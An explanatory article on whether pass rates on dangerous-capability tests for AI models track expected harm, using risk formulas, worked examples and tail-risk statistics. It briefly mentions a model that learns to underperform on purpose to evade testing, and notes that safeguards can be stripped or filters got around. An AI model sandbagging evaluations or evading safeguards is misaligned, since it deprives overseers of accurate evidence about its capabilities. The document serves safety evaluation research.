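# Do pass rates on dangerous-capability tests track expected harm?

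## What dangerous-capability tests measure and what expected harm means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, regardless of whether it would do so in use. AI developers and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests before a model is released. The tests mainly cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers use the results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and outside readers often treat them as a measure of how much risk the model brings.

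Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026), and a test of a model measures neither. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as a potential for harm, while realized harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters catch afterwards.

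The Virology Capabilities Test, an example from biology, has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. A text-only test uses the 107 questions that don't require images. Human experts answered 21.1% of those correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model that got half of them right would far outscore the experts and show practical knowledge of virology, but its score would not show that anyone could make anything with the model's help.

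The cyber example is closer to the real activity. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access to them, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

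### From a threat scenario to a pass mark

A dangerous-capability test starts from a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an imaginary case in which an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official worries that it would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, then narrows the threat to employees of the infrastructure companies, within one jurisdiction and over the next year. This rules out testing for several capabilities, because such an employee can already program and already knows the target, so AI help with either would add little. The employee lacks the skill to move from one system to another inside a network, so the official sets the danger level at doing this without being detected by standard security products. An official who worried about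 outsiders would have ended up with a different test.

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will treat a model as dangerous and add safeguards. Gekker and colleagues want such a threshold to be convenient to measure and to correspond strongly to the threat. They also want experts to be able to agree, after seeing the results, on whether a model has crossed it.

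The threshold usually describes something nobody can test directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon. Running that experiment would be unethical, but testers can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on the relevant science. The exam is a proxy task, meaning that its result should be evidence about the capability that matters. Other proxies include written answers that experts grade, practical tasks that the model does with software tools, and trials in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists Meta's tests for one of its models, including private tests built around deliberate stand-ins for harmful biological agents. It warns that the suite does not cover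 every capability that could help in real-world use.

Next the developer needs a pass mark, the score at which it will count the test as passed. This is often based on how human experts perform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes that a model reaches the mark for troubleshooting biological protocols when its error rate falls to 41.3%, the average for experts on two published tests. Models in that study came close with little effort to bring out their best performance, and the report says that more effort might already take them past the mark. The human baseline can also be uncertain. AISI gives the average score of PhD-level biologists on its own set of biology questions as 40–50% in its text but 38% in the caption of its chart.

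The pass mark can be set below the capability threshold, which is the level the developer considers dangerous. As Shah and colleagues describe, developers cannot test continuously while a model is in training, so they leave a buffer between the two, measured in computing power or months. A model that reaches the pass mark may therefore still be well below the threshold.

### Four results that go by the name of pass rate

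People use "pass rate" for at least four results, and the differences affect what anyone can infer about harm.

The simplest pass rate is the share of tasks solved, such as the share of 107 virology questions answered correctly, which measures breadth. The share of repeated attempts that succeed measures reliability on one task. The two can differ a good deal for a single model. On AISI's simulated network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts (30%), but averaged 22 of the 32 steps (69%) across those attempts.

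Some published pass rates average over both tasks and attempts. AISI also reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. That figure averages over the tasks and about five runs of each. It would be the same if the model solved 73% of the tasks every time and the rest never, or if it solved every task on 73% of tries. In the first case, retrying would not help an attacker solve the other 27% of tasks, but in the second, at least one of five independent tries at a task would succeed more than 99% of the time.

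A pass rate can also be the share of people who succeed when they attempt a task with the model's help. This number means little without a comparison group, so testers run controlled trials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes these as studies with a treatment group that has access to the model and a control group. The difference between the groups is called uplift, which is how much access to a model raises people's success over what they achieve with other tools. Reports often express uplift in odds, which are easy to mistake for success rates. In one study that CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented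 figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the model group succeeded, which is 3.4 times the success rate, not 4.7 times.

The last kind of result is a yes-or-no finding that a model has met a capability threshold, a decision that may rest on several tests and expert judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that predates a February 2026 rewrite. Under that version, a threshold was the point where risk rises meaningfully under the existing safeguards and they need an upgrade. One threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. A pass rate alone can't determine what counts as significant help.

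### Expected harm, exceedance probability and uplift

Expected harm is the average loss per year over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability, in deaths or in dollars. For the misuse of AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split it by pathway, that is, by each distinct way in which an attack could come about:

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

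Here $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year along pathway $j$, $P_j$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total across all pathways with the model in the world minus the total without it. A multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and possibly more than 1 for open release of the model's weights, because users can then strip out the safeguards.

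A capability test mainly provides evidence about $P_j$. It can also provide evidence about $N_j$, if easier attacks tempt more people, and about $h_j$, if better attacks do more damage, but it doesn't measure either one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 2% chance of success. Nine in ten successful attacks kill 100 people each and the tenth kills 10,000, so a successful attack kills 1,090 people on average. A new model then raises each group's chance of success to 3% and changes nothing else.

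| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Expected deaths per year | 218 | 327 |
| Chance of 100 or more deaths in a year | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| Chance of 10,000 or more deaths in a year | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The uplift is one percentage point per attempt, and the model adds 109 expected deaths a year. Without the model, about four years in five have no deaths. Of the 218 expected deaths, 200 come from the rare attacks that kill 10,000 people.

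The last two rows of the table are exceedance probabilities, the chances that losses in a period reach or pass a stated level. Plotting this probability for every level of loss gives an exceedance curve, and the area under it equals the expected loss. One point on the curve is much less informative. If the worst attacks killed 20,000 people instead of 10,000, expected harm without the model would rise from 218 deaths to 418, but the chance of reaching 10,000 deaths would stay at 2%. AI laws tend to name a single level. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarize them, concern catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

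Comparisons with a baseline also need absolute numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same uplift on a test can mean very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people attempt the harmful activity and how much damage they already do.

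### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also distinguished capability thresholds, which describe a model, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of real-world harm that a decision-maker will accept. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

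AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names them as the most common type in biosafety. Koessler and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk, because risk stems from what the model can do but also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. The case for using capability anyway is that testers can evaluate it more reliably than risk. There are few past incidents on which to base estimates of AI risk, and the knowledge that would improve those estimates is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about people who might misuse the models.

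Because of this trade-off, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Gekker and colleagues agree, because a dispute over where to set a threshold does less damage while people are designing a test than after the results arrive. This is a good argument for measuring capability, but it does not establish how closely capability tracks risk. Koessler and colleagues also had doubts about how companies were choosing thresholds in 2024, because companies seemed to consider whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm but not how likely that was. Thresholds chosen this way can be too strict, and they can unintentionally correspond to different levels of risk for different capabilities.

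A risk threshold can take forms other than a limit on expected harm. Anterola and colleagues credit Koessler and colleagues with recommending expected harm as the natural measure for misuse, but Koessler and colleagues treat an expected value as one possible form of threshold. They note that regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths. These limits can be drawn as a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths, much like an exceedance curve.

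Companies do not always distinguish capability from risk in their wording. Anterola and colleagues compare two cyber thresholds from 2025. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model gives enough help to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

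### Three senses in which a pass rate could track harm

In the weakest sense, pass rates track expected harm if the model with the higher pass rate also brings the higher expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes biology benchmarks as giving indications of capability that are comparable across models, but harm may not follow the same order as capability. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how much expected harm differs between models. For example, three models might solve 40%, 60% and 80% of the tasks on a test and bring 5, 6 and 300 expected deaths a year. The ranking is correct, but the first 20-point increase corresponds to one extra expected death a year and the second to 294.

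In a stronger sense, a pass rate tracks expected harm if someone who has the score can state the expected loss, at least within a range. Anterola and colleagues attempt this for cyberattacks, using parameter values that they describe as their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they find the evidence too thin to support a numerical estimate.

In the remaining sense, pass rates track expected harm if models below the pass mark bring acceptable risk and models above it bring unacceptable risk unless the developer adds safeguards. For the three imaginary models and a limit of 100 expected deaths, a mark at either 65% or 70% would separate the models correctly, and nobody would need to know the harm at any particular score. A mark at 50% would restrict a model that did not need it, and one at 90% would leave the dangerous model unrestricted. Someone must also have chosen the limit of 100,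 which is a risk threshold even if the developer has not written it down.

Developers rely on this sense most when a model scores low. Shah and colleagues say they would typically use such tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the capability, so no safeguards are necessary. The argument depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, and Shah and colleagues concede that someone with bad intentions may try much harder.

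## When a higher pass rate implies higher expected harm

Whether the model with the higher pass rate also brings the higher expected harm depends on what else goes into the harm. The formula that Anterola and colleagues use multiplies attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Counting attempts per person, and separating the chance of getting past safeguards from the chance of succeeding afterwards, gives five factors:

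$$E[H] = A \times n \times u \times p \times h$$

Here $A$ is the number of people or groups who might try to cause harm in a particular way, and $n$ is the number of attempts each makes per year. $u$ is the share of attempts that get usable help from the model despite its safeguards, $p$ is the chance that an attempt with that help succeeds, and $h$ is the average harm from a success. A capability test mainly provides evidence about $p$.

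Some of this harm would have happened without the model. If people succeed with probability $p_0$ using other tools, the model adds

$$A \times n \times u \times (p - p_0) \times h$$

provided it doesn't change who tries, how often they try or how much damage they do.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a similar formula for novices, whose chance of success depends on how long they work at it:

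$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

In this version, $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected damage from a success, $f(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards use up some of people's time instead of blocking a fixed share of attempts. Someone who will spend 100 days, and loses 40 of them to getting around the safeguards, has the same chance of success as someone who spends 60 days with an unprotected model. Safeguards are therefore less effective against people who are willing to spend more time, a difference that a single value of $u$ cannot represent.

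The formula assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that a model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

### When the ranking of models holds

Suppose model 1 has a higher chance of success per attempt than model 2. The ratio of their expected harms is

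$$\frac{E_1}{E_2} = \frac{p_1}{p_2} \times \frac{A_1 n_1 u_1 h_1}{A_2 n_2 u_2 h_2}$$

Model 1 has higher expected harm if its higher $p$ outweighs any shortfall in the other factors combined. This is certain if the other factors are equal for the two models or higher for model 1. Otherwise, it depends on the values of the factors.

Suppose model 1 solves 40% of the tasks on a test, and its safeguards let 1% of misuse through. Model 2 solves 20%, but its developer has released the weights, so all misuse gets through. If the chance of success equals the pass rate and the other factors are the same, model 1 causes one fiftieth as much expected harm as model 2 (0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004, against 0.20). To cause more, model 1 would need a pass rate over 100 times model 2's, but even a perfect score would be only five times as high. Among models that already score well, pass rates can differ by only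 a small factor, while the share of misuse that gets through can differ by a factor of 100 or more. How a developer releases such a model can therefore easily matter more than its score.

The example counts all harm done with a model's help. If 20% of attempts would have succeeded with other tools, the open model adds no harm and the closed one adds a little, so their ranking by harm reverses.

Developers' policies call for stronger safeguards on models that pass a dangerous-capability test than on models that fail. If developers follow these policies, $u$ falls as $p$ rises.

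*FUSE* provides some evidence from commercial models. It tested 12 of them on their knowledge of biology and chemistry, then gave them 200 open-ended technical requests with potential for misuse. Its "expected harm" score multiplies how often a model complied by how usable its answers were. The score doesn't account for who is asking or what they would do with the answers. GPT-5.5 scored highest on knowledge and GPT-3.5-Turbo lowest, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had the higher expected-harm score, 69.6 against 64.1 on a 100-point scale. Across the 12 models, the published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.25 between expected harm and average knowledge in the two subjects, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with so few models. The correlation between expected harm and the share of requests that a model refused or left blank was −0.92.

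The models' ranking also depends on whether blank replies count as refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 1% of the requests in writing and returned nothing for another 17%, probably because a filter outside the model removed the answers. Its expected-harm score is the third-lowest of the 12 models if blank replies count as refusals, and the highest if they don't. The higher score is closer to the expected harm if someone got around the filter.

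*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks. Models complied with about 90% of the requests in its test and gave accurate help with about 50%. The paper still concluded that this kind of misuse was not a high-risk scenario at the time, because the help sped up existing techniques but didn't enable new ones. Faster attacks can still increase expected harm, though, because each person can carry out more of them, which raises $n$.

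Capability can also change the factors that a test doesn't measure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They asked human experts, and language models standing in for experts, how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the estimated increase in harm, and none dominated. A better model might let attackers attack larger and better-defended targets, which would raise $h$. These estimates are judgements, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, the ranking by pass rate holds and harm grows faster than the pass rate. Raising each of the four factors by 20% would about double expected harm (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

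A model that finds weaknesses in software can also help defenders fix them, which lowers $p$ for every attacker. Anterola and colleagues set this effect to zero in their cyber model and list that as a limitation.

### From success on a task to success in an attack

The example of the two models treated the pass rate as the chance that an attack succeeds. The pass rate usually differs from that chance, because an attack has several steps and an attacker may be able to try more than once.

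If an attack has five equally hard steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵). If success per step rises to 80%, the attack succeeds in about 33% of attempts (0.8⁵). A 1.6-fold increase in the pass rate on each step therefore increases expected harm more than tenfold.

Anterola and colleagues explain that multiplying the probabilities of success at each step gives the exact probability for the whole attack only when each one is conditional on success in all the earlier steps. Pass rates from separate tests may not be conditional in this way. If half of all attackers can do every step and the other half can do none, each step has a 50% success rate and so does the whole attack, but multiplying the step rates would give a lower figure.

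Results from AISI's simulated 32-step attack roughly fit the pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and GPT-5.5 averaged 22, according to figures collected by Anterola and colleagues. If all steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, these averages would correspond to success rates of about 95% and 98% per step, and to chances of about 22% and 46% of finishing the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 actually finished 0 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10. Claude Mythos Preview, which had the same average as GPT-5.5, finished 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. The real steps are not equally hard and ten attempts is a small sample, but the calculation illustrates how raising the success rate per step by two or three percentage points can double the chance of finishing.

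Which steps a test covers also matters. Making a biological weapon takes information, materials and hands-on skill, and Anterola and colleagues note that most existing tests concentrate on the information. They argue that even a large improvement there may not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical steps remain very unlikely to succeed. That is right about the absolute chance, but a reader could wrongly infer that expected harm would also change little. Suppose success on each of four informational steps rises from 50% to 80%, while one physical step stays at 2%. The overall chance rises by less than one percentage point, from 0.13% to 0.82%, but expected harm grows by a factor of 6.6, the same factor as if the physical step were easy.

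A test that omits a step can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model raises the success rate on each of four informational steps to 80% but leaves the physical step at 2%, while another raises the informational steps to only 60% but the physical step to 10%. A test of the informational steps would rank the first model higher, yet the second gives a higher overall chance of success, 1.3% against 0.8%. To rank models reliably, a test has to cover the step that limits success, unless the models help with that step equally.

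Some steps can also be done in more than one way. If two independent routes have a 30% and a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a step as if it had only one route understates the risk.

Repeated attempts also change how the pass rate relates to expected harm. If attempts are free and independent, a 1% success rate gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The table compares this case with the five-step chain.

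| Success rate on one task | Chance of completing five such steps | Chance of at least one success in 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | below 0.001% | 26% |
| 1% | below 0.001% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.03% | above 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | above 99.9% |
| 80% | 33% | above 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | above 99.9% |

In the chain, most of the increase in expected harm comes at high pass rates. With free attempts, nearly all of it comes below 1%, where an ordinary test can hardly distinguish between models. For example, models with success rates of 0.1% and 1% would average 0.1 successes and one success in 100 attempts.

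Assuming that the attacker can retry freely is a strong assumption, because the attacker must be able to tell when an attempt has worked, have enough materials and avoid getting caught. Repeated attempts should be counted in $p$ only when the attacker needs just one success. If every success does separate harm, they should be counted in $n$, and 300 attempts with a 1% chance of success each produce three successes on average.

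Retries help an attacker most when a failed step can be repeated without restarting the chain. In the five-step chain with 50% success per step, three tries at each step raise the overall chance of success from 3% to 51%, while three tries at the whole chain raise it to only 9%.

These calculations also change the comparison between the closed model that passes 40% and the open model that passes 20%. If the pass rates apply to each of five steps, doubling the rate multiplies the chance of success by 32, and the closed model's expected harm is about a third of the open model's instead of a fiftieth. If one success in 300 free attempts is enough, both models are almost certain to succeed once someone has access, and the closed model's expected harm is a hundredth of the open model's.

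A test can't rank models that all score 0% or all score 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to complete AISI's simulated attack in 15 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 10, although they averaged 11 and 16 steps respectively. Anterola and colleagues put both models' chance of success below 5%, but there were too few attempts to establish that. A model with a 5% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. The results also apply only to the test's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Performance on the simulated attack kept improving as the limit was raised, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never finishes within 100 million tokens might finish with more.

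FUSE gave three models a set of public cybersecurity questions, and all three answered more than 98% correctly, but their scores for resisting harmful requests ranged from 31.6 to 61.2 out of 100. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, as an indicator of risk because the best models were also near the top of the scale, already solving about 93% of the tasks.

### What passing and failing show

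When a test is much easier than the dangerous activity, failing it is more informative than passing it. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide a beginner through laboratory work. A model that can answer them may only be giving beginners information they could find online. If it passes an exam designed to defeat web searches, it may still be unable to help them fix what goes wrong in the laboratory. If it also passes a troubleshooting test, a beginner may not know what to ask it or may lack the manual skill to follow its advice. Even a trial in which beginners succeed with the model's help leaves room for doubt, because the task may have been easier than the dangerous one and the laboratory better than any they could otherwise use.

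Developers respond to each pass by writing a harder test. As a result, a dangerous model could pass every available test and decision-makers could still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. One proposed remedy is to start with a test that would convince most people, such as a large trial in which beginners attempt a harmless version of the whole task, and to agree in advance on what result would require action.

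Bayes' rule shows how the asymmetry arises. Suppose, using invented figures, that before any test there is a 10% chance that a model could help a beginner cause severe harm. On an easy test, 99% of models with this ability pass, but so do 50% of models without it. On a hard test, 50% of models with the ability pass, compared with 2% of those without it. The table also includes an easy test on which weak elicitation causes 40% of the models that should pass to fail.

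| Test | Chance that the model has the ability after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test, strong elicitation | 0.2% | 18% |
| Easy test, weak elicitation | 6% | 18% |
| Hard test | 5% | 74% |

With strong elicitation, failing the easy test nearly rules out the ability, while passing it less than doubles the probability that the model has the ability. The hard test is much better at confirming the ability and much worse at ruling it out.

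Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object to the reassuring half of this argument. A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to use it. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With Project Naptime, a different set of tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. They conclude that testing can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell when testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

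In the table, weak elicitation leaves the meaning of a pass unchanged but raises the chance that a failing model has the ability from 0.2% to 6%. A fail is still evidence against the ability, since 6% is below the 10% prior, but it is far too weak to support a claim that misuse is implausible, which is the use Shah and colleagues propose for such results.

A model's failure on the easier test is even weaker evidence about the next model. Developers who rely on that failure while they continue training assume that the easier ability will appear well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two could emerge together, or close enough that the dangerous one appears before the next scheduled test. The next model could then be dangerous even though the previous one failed the easier test.

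For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle to their claim about upper bounds. Testers need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. They can also have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on dangerous tasks. If the model still fails with these advantages, that is good evidence that amateurs couldn't get it to do the task. It is weaker evidence about states, which may have more skill and money than the testers. The testers' advantage also largely disappears if the developer releases the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought the tests of 2024 didn't qualify for the exception, because they were very likely to miss important threats or to elicit too little of what models could do.

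Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on what a success proves. A developer would have to strengthen safeguards once a model with a fixed computing budget completes AISI's simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run can't trigger the requirement. But one success in any number of attempts already puts the lower end above zero, so the rule doesn't prevent this. It may still be reasonable if the aim is to act on the first proof of the capability.

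### How often testing detects a threshold crossing

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically what tests miss. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. An AI system has a true level $y_t$, which rises over time, and testers have tests aimed at different levels. A test can detect a capability only if it is aimed at or below the true level, and it does so at a rate $r(y)$, called test sensitivity. The testers' estimate of danger, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level that any test detects.

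The estimate falls at or below some level $y$ only if every test between $y$ and the true level misses. Divide that range into many small intervals of width $du$. The chance that the tests in one interval miss is $1 - r(u)\,du$, and multiplying these chances together gives

$$P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If sensitivity has the same value $k$ at every level, the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold $y^*$ is

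$$1 - e^{-k(y_t - y^*)}$$

The chance that the tests detect a system is zero when it crosses the threshold and rises as it moves further past. With $k = 2$, the tests detect a system one level above the threshold 86% of the time, and with $k = 0.5$ only 39% of the time. A negative result is therefore better evidence that a system is not far above the threshold than that it is below the threshold.

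The estimate is also too low on average, because the tests can fail to detect the true level but can't indicate a higher one. The shortfall settles at about $1/k$, which is half a level for $k = 2$ and two levels for $k = 0.5$. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but it is negative under their own definition, the average estimate minus the true level.

In their worked scenarios, Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 and let danger rise by one level per time step. If sensitivity is constant up to level 10, the less sensitive tests have just under a 0.1 chance of never detecting the crossing. When they do detect it, the average delay is 1.5 time steps, compared with 0.5 for the more sensitive tests. Bova and colleagues then let sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to build tests for more dangerous systems. The chance that the less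 sensitive tests never detect the crossing rises to 0.4, since $e^{-(0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4)} \approx 0.41$. For the more sensitive tests, it rises to about 0.1. If the threshold is above the level at which sensitivity drops, each set of tests misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Detecting that a system has crossed the threshold thus depends on tests at and above it, because a system that hasn't crossed it could produce the same results on tests below it. But if testers put all their effort there, they would get little warning that systems were approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a testing budget between the threshold and the levels near the best current systems.

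In this model, a system that solves one very dangerous task but fails twenty easier ones gets a high estimate despite its low pass rate. If harm comes mainly from the most dangerous capabilities, the hardest task solved may be better than the pass rate for ranking systems by expected harm. But the model doesn't include harm, so it can't show which measure is better.

Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real evaluations combine several sets of tests, which a single scale captures poorly. Tests can also produce false positives, which the model excludes, and the rate at which they miss a capability may change as systems improve, for example if a system learns to underperform on purpose. The values of $k$ in the scenarios are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI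 systems, and could not work out the tests' sensitivity from the results. Evaluators would need separate experiments to check each test's calibration.

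## Probability of exceeding a loss compared with expected loss

A capability test provides little evidence about $h$, the average harm from a successful attack, so an estimate of expected harm needs another source for it. Forecasters often avoid estimating $h$ by estimating an exceedance probability instead, such as the chance that an event kills at least 100,000 people within a year. Some forecasts of AI-related epidemics take this form. An exceedance probability is easier to estimate and check than an expected loss, but how much it leaves out depends on the distribution's tail, which covers the largest losses.

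### Expected loss as an area

If $X$ is the loss in a year and $S(x)$ is the chance that the loss is greater than $x$, the area under the exceedance curve is

$$E[X] = \int_0^\infty S(x)\,dx$$

A year with 500 deaths passes every level from 0 up to 500, so it adds 500 to the area, weighted by its probability.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from outcomes above a level $K$ into two terms:

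$$G_K = K\,S(K) + \int_K^\infty S(x)\,dx$$

The term $K\,S(K)$ counts every loss above $K$ as if it were exactly $K$, and the integral adds the excess over $K$. A forecast of the probability that the loss exceeds $K$ determines $K\,S(K)$ but not the integral.

Taleb's *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020) compares $G_K$ with $K\,S(K)$ for different kinds of tail. If the tail is thin, as in a normal distribution, the ratio of $G_K$ to $K\,S(K)$ tends to 1 as $K$ rises. For a standard normal variable, the ratio is 1.14 at the threshold it exceeds 1% of the time and 1.06 at the threshold it exceeds once in 10,000 times. For events this rare, multiplying the threshold by the probability of exceeding it gives a result close to $G_K$.

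Under a power law it does not. The chance of passing a level $x$ above $K$ is then

$$S(x) = S(K)\left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^a$$

where $a$ is the tail index. With an index of 3, doubling the loss divides the chance of passing it by 8. With an index of 1.16, it divides the chance by only about 2.2. If $a$ is above 1, the integral equals $K\,S(K)/(a-1)$, and therefore

$$\frac{G_K}{K\,S(K)} = \frac{a}{a-1}$$

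This ratio is the same at every threshold in the tail, so choosing a more extreme threshold does not bring it closer to 1.

Suppose two threats each have a 1% chance per year of killing at least 100,000 people. One has a tail index of 3 and the other has an index of 1.16, which corresponds to the "80/20" pattern Pareto found in Italy, where 20% of people owned 80% of the land.

| | Tail index 3 | Tail index 1.16 |
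|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 100,000 deaths in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least 1 million deaths | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| Average deaths if at least 100,000 die | 150,000 | 725,000 |
| Expected deaths per year from such events | 1,500 | 7,250 |

A forecaster who correctly gave both threats a 1% chance would have no reason to rank one above the other, even though one has almost five times the expected deaths of the other. Asking about 1 million deaths as well would separate them, but only if forecasters could tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.07% chance. Small differences in the index greatly change expected deaths when it is close to 1. If it were 1.1 instead of 1.16, expected deaths would be 11,000 a year.

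### When the probability falls and the loss rises

*Real Life Is Not a Casino*, Taleb's essay for the website Edge, describes a quiz he gave to mathematics students. In a normal distribution, an outcome has about a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation above the mean. The students had to guess whether this chance is higher or lower in a distribution with fatter tails but the same mean and variance. Most of the graduate students got it wrong. The chance is lower, but the outcomes that pass that level go further beyond it.

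His 2020 paper works out a similar case for the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm, and hold the average loss fixed at $m$. Then

$$P(X > m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sigma}{2}\right), \qquad G_m = m\,\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $\sigma$ rises, the chance of passing $m$ falls towards zero, while the expected loss from outcomes above $m$ rises towards the whole of $m$. The table applies this to a threat that kills 1,000 people a year on average.

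| $\sigma$ | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | Expected deaths from years with more than 1,000 | Average deaths in those years | Chance of more than 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 691 | 2,200 | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 16% | 841 | 5,300 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 977 | 43,000 | 0.08% |

Total expected deaths are 1,000 in every row. Nearly all of the harm from the threat in the last row comes from rare disasters, yet that threat would look by far the safest to someone who considered only the chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

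The reversal depends on the threshold, which is easy to miss in Taleb's account. The chance of more than 100,000 deaths rises as $\sigma$ goes from 1 to 2, peaks at about 0.12% when $\sigma$ is near 3, and then falls. Fatter tails make moderately bad years less common and very bad years more common, so a threshold well above the average loss is less likely to mislead in this way.

Taleb's favourite example from finance is Morgan Stanley, which foresaw the American mortgage crisis and hedged against it. The bank's position made money if house prices fell moderately but lost money if they fell a long way, and it ended up losing about $10 billion.

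### Value at risk, expected shortfall and insurers' curves

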